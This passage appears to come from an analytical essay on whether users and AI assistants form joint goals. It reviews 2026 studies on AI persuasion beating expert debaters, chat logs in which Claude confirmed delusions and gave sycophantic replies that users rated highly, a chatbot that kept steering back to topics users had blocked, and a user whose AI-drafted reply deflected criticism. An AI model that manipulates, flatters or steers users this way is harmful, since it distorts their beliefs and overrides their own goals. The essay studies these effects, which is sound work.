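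In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. They worked with an accurate program, one that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one that made large random errors. They thought the accurate program had influenced them most, but the biased program had made them more biased by as much as the accurate one had made them more accurate. This is a problem for any test that relies on asking users where their goals came from. The teacher might remember the assistant's good advice about scanning and not notice how its suggestions about readers had affected her.

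The researchers also tested whether people's judgement remained changed after the AI's output was removed. They showed 100 people sets of six photographs and asked who in each set was most likely to be a financial manager. Some of them then saw images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed White men. When they repeated the task without these images, they chose White men more often than before, while people who had seen abstract patterns instead did not. We would expect a change caused by influence to continue without the AI, as this one did, but the researchers measured it only until the end of the experiment.

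### Fourteen minutes of persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models and humans could change people's opinions. The four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a human or one of several AI models, and the researchers did not tell people which. For comparison, some people chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

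The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the AI moved ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then came back for eight hours of practice with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

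The AI lost its advantage over these coached debaters when the researchers made it write messages as short as theirs and wait about a minute and a half before replying. The slower AI had as many exchanges with each person as the unrestricted one but moved them about 4 points less, so more exchanges can't explain why the unrestricted AI was so persuasive. The number of factual claims is a better explanation, since the unrestricted AI made about 37 in each conversation and the slower one about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. If the claims account for most of the persuasion, a recording of them might work nearly as well as a live conversation, but the researchers did not test this.

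*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting findings on whether tailoring messages to the individual makes them more persuasive. One study found that messages an AI had adapted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, while an earlier study by Hackenburg found only small effects. The smaller the effect of tailoring, the less reason there is to expect that a particular user and a particular assistant will reach an outcome that other pairings would not. Tailoring might matter more in a long relationship, though, because an assistant with six months of notes has much more information about the user than a profile contains.

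In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21. This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring both members' goals in advance. The researchers asked people beforehand how willing they were to donate, and knew the AI's goal because they had written its instructions.

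However, the researchers measured only the outcome they had told the AI to pursue. Donations could show whether the AI had succeeded, but not whether the person and the AI had begun to pursue something else. The researchers also did not measure the user's influence on the AI. A user could change which arguments the AI gave, but not what it argued for, because its instructions fixed that. The results are strong evidence that an AI can serve somebody else's goal by influencing a user, but they are not evidence for or against joint goals.

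When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 rated the policies a second time, typically ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Nothing in people's lives seems to have maintained the change, which looks more like drift than like a goal they had made their own. However, a 14-minute conversation is a poor guide to the effect of 180 evenings, and Hackenburg and colleagues want future work to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

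### Evidence from chat logs

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers worked from the ratings and summaries.

The researchers were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. This is close to the question of whether a goal is the teacher's own. But the researchers could rarely tell someone's values from chat logs, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they counted conversations in which the AI confirmed a delusion,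 told a user that her partner was a narcissist, or wrote a break-up message for her to send.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and was more common than severe potential for any other form of disempowerment. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

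The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened:

| | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Actions that did not fit the user's values | 0.018% |
| Value judgements that were not the user's own | None found |

These figures are probably too low. Someone who regrets sending a message may never return to the chat to say so, and someone whose values have shifted may not notice.

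What users said afterwards depended on the kind of harm. Some who had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the AI came back upset, saying that it didn't sound like them and that they should have trusted their own intuition. Most of those who had come to believe something false went on believing it, even after ending relationships or losing money. The first group is like the dismayed teacher, who would reject her goal if she saw how it arose, while the second group has not yet seen how their beliefs arose. Nothing in either case suggests that the user and the AI had a goal as a pair. For example, a man who sends his ex-wife a message he wouldn't have written, and regrets it at once, has acted under ordinary influence.

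Conversations that distorted users' beliefs usually escalated. Typically, the user asked for confirmation, the AI gave it, and the user built further claims on top. These real conversations show the amplification that mathematical models of delusional spirals describe. Users who asked the AI for moral verdicts or for words to send usually came back with further decisions, but not larger ones, as the conversation went on.

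Some users in romantic relationships with an AI wrote "memory files" containing its name, their anniversaries and their shared history, so that the AI's persona would carry over from one conversation to the next. This is the closest thing in the logs to getting round an obstacle. But the users preserved the relationship themselves and said openly that they wanted to, so the simplest explanation is that the goal was their own. The same explanation fits many of the people who rescued personas in Lopez's cases.

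The developer's training might also cause some of these patterns. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A company that trained its model on such ratings could therefore encourage disempowerment without intending to. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises related research, published in Science in 2026, which found that sycophantic replies increased people's trust in an AI and their dependence on it while making them less willing to repair conflicts with others.

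Sharma and colleagues tested this possibility with a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, then picked the highest-scoring reply for each prompt. Selecting replies this way made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common.

The ratings are rough. More than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level of the human's rating unless the human had chosen "severe".

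The researchers could look at only one conversation at a time, which is a more serious limitation for the question of joint goals. The teacher's 180 evenings would have looked like unrelated chats, mostly about captions and scans, and the first filter might have discarded many of them as technical. Nobody reading the rest would have known that she had asked for a booklet in January.

### A month with a chatbot that had plans

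The study of the chatbot Day covered a longer period and included interviews. Before each session, one language model read all of the participant's past conversations with Day and wrote a profile of the participant, a list of memories and some goals for the next conversation. A second model, with all of this in its context, then talked to the participant. Yun and colleagues also gave Day one of two general strategies: it either kept exploring a topic in depth or acted bored and changed the subject. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 participants talked to both versions.

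Participants often resisted, which created informal obstacles for Day. One woman tried to move the conversation away from law school, but Day kept bringing it back. Another participant answered Day's questions with questions. When a chatbot returns to a topic the user has blocked, the chatbot is the one pursuing it. The woman who had tried to avoid discussing law school drew the same conclusion after the researchers showed her Day's instructions, calling Day "the mastermind of our conversation".

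Participants and Day influenced each other. One participant asked Day to be more critical and it complied, while another started using exclamation marks because Day did. Twelve of the 22 participants acted on Day's suggestions. One went to a bookshop with his girlfriend, and others stopped to meditate in the middle of a chat.

Yun and colleagues classified some of what happened as "hybrid", including goals that seemed to emerge from both the person and the chatbot. In their example of a hybrid intention, a participant was delighted that Day had asked about something he could discuss for years. But he was already interested in the subject, so Day's question gave him a chance to talk about it rather than a new goal.

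One of the goals that the first model wrote was to explore the emotional and philosophical significance of the coffee that a participant drank every day but disliked. She hadn't asked for this, and no engineer had thought of it. The goal came from her history with Day. It was still the AI's goal, because it was in the AI's instructions and the AI would have pursued it whether or not she cared about coffee. A goal can therefore come from a particular relationship between a person and an AI and belong only to the AI.

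The interviews are weaker evidence about who was in control. One participant believed that Day had learned to stop going deeper as the two of them adjusted to each other, but Day was following a fixed strategy that never went deeper with anyone. The study was about how people perceive agency, so this isn't a flaw in it, but a participant's feeling of shared control can't establish that control was shared.

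The researchers also did not measure, before the month began, what each participant wanted from it. The study gave them all one goal, to complete eight short sessions for payment. One participant said he might have talked differently if he had realised sooner that he had done enough. Some also tailored what they said because they knew the wider research was about their values.

### A second brain that took over decisions

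*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes a single case, in which Cheng handed decisions to an AI system Cheng had designed. One of the two outside observers joined as co-author after the events. The paper draws on dated messages as well as memory, but Cheng interpreted the evidence about Cheng's own case.

In early February 2026, Cheng spent about three days writing instructions for a commercial language model, finishing after a night without sleep. The result, "System A", was supposed to be a "second brain" that would support Cheng's thinking. It had an analytical mode, an emotional mode, and a third for examining the system itself. One of its files described Cheng's values, attachments and self-image. Two days later, while Cheng was sharing their screen on a call, one observer noticed that Cheng had stopped answering him and was typing his words into the model instead.

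The other observer's experience is the most suggestive evidence in any of the five studies. Cheng had asked him for criticism because it would not come from an AI. When he sent four points, Cheng added a new file to System A so that it could imitate Cheng's style, had it write the reply, and sent it without saying where it came from. The observer thought the reply sounded like a bot. Cheng and the system together thus deflected outside criticism that Cheng had wanted, by a method they had not used before.

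If this was a joint goal, it was something like keeping outsiders out of the collaboration. But almost any language model will draft a reply to criticism when a user asks for one, so we need not suppose that the system was protecting anything. Cheng built the new file and may have resisted the criticism, as people often do even when they asked for it. Separating these explanations would have required sending Cheng similar criticism when Cheng had only a plain assistant that followed instructions.

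Cheng and Song suggest that the goal had drifted before the system was even finished. Their evidence is a message Cheng sent on the morning of its completion, which says, in translation, "It can think for me, it can reflect for me." A second brain helps its owner think, so a system that thinks for its owner is something different. But a message from the last morning can't show what Cheng had wanted three days earlier. Cheng and Song also take the message to mean that Cheng understood the system this way from the outset. If so, the goal didn't drift, because Cheng had wanted to hand over decisions all along.

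AI influence could also have come earlier. The project followed a conversation in which a language model remarked, unprompted, on how abruptly Cheng switched between emotional and analytical talk. The design of System A was partly a response to that remark. Cheng's goals for the system may never have been free of AI influence.

The separation was informal too. Cheng's behaviour changed back when an observer interrupted the sessions, and Cheng confessed to the other observer the next morning, after taking a sedating medicine and sleeping. Cheng returned to System A the following day, for reasons the paper lists as unknown, and used it for the last time two days later, having become bored with it. If the two had a joint goal, we would expect the behaviour to stop when they were apart and resume when they were reunited, but people also behave this way with cigarettes and computer games. System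 A also did nothing to regain Cheng's interest.

A bipolar episode is another possible explanation. Cheng has been diagnosed with bipolar I disorder and had been short of sleep. The paper points out that Cheng had gone five years without an episode, but accepts that one cannot be ruled out.

Cheng then built "System B", which required the user to delete the conversation and start a new one before changing modes. It caused no similar trouble. This resembles swapping the notes while keeping the same user and type of model, except that Cheng had just recovered and knew what to look out for. The paper describes only one use of System B in any detail, helping to write an email.

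The technical argument for System B has a practical use in designing swaps. A language model uses a calculation called attention to weigh each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. The weight on piece $i$ is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $q$ is a list of numbers that represents what the model is looking for, $k_i$ is a list that represents what piece $i$ offers, and $d$ is the length of these lists. An exponential is always positive, so the weight can be tiny but never zero. Telling the model to ignore a file adds more text to compete with the file and does not remove it. How much the file still affects the reply is another matter, which Cheng and Song did not measure, and they acknowledge that models follow such instructions fairly well. But researchers who want to know what an assistant does without its notes should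 delete them, and not just tell it to disregard them.

### The studies against the tests

None of the five studies measured synergy or compared a live conversation with a recording of one. The table shows how far they went with the other tests:

| Study | Starting goals | Member removed or replaced | Obstacles | Separation | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot | Judgements only | Yes, people worked alone or with human partners | None | Minutes | Influence |
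| Hackenburg and colleagues | Users' attitudes and the AI's instructions | Yes, human persuaders and several AI models | None | Months, without a reunion | A goal given to the AI, pursued through influence |
| Sharma and colleagues | Unknown | No | None by design | None | Influence, or users who wanted to defer |
| Yun and colleagues | The AI's only | No, but Day's strategy changed | Informal, when users resisted | None | A goal of the AI, with influence both ways |
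| Cheng and Song | Reconstructed afterwards | Partly, with System B | One, informal | Days, with several returns | The user's own goal, influence or illness |

None of these studies measured what the person and the AI system each wanted and then tested whether the pair defended a different goal. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what each wanted but gave people and AI systems no time to develop a goal together. Cheng and Song describe something like a pair defending a different goal, but they have no reliable record of what Cheng wanted at the start.

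This is only weak evidence against joint goals, because these studies would probably have found none even if joint goals were fairly common. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance that some long-running pairs have joint goals. If the five studies together had a 1 per cent chance of detecting one, finding nothing should lower her estimate only to about 49.7 per cent. If five studies had instead used obstacles, separations and swaps, and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting a joint goal, finding nothing would lower it to about 3 per cent.
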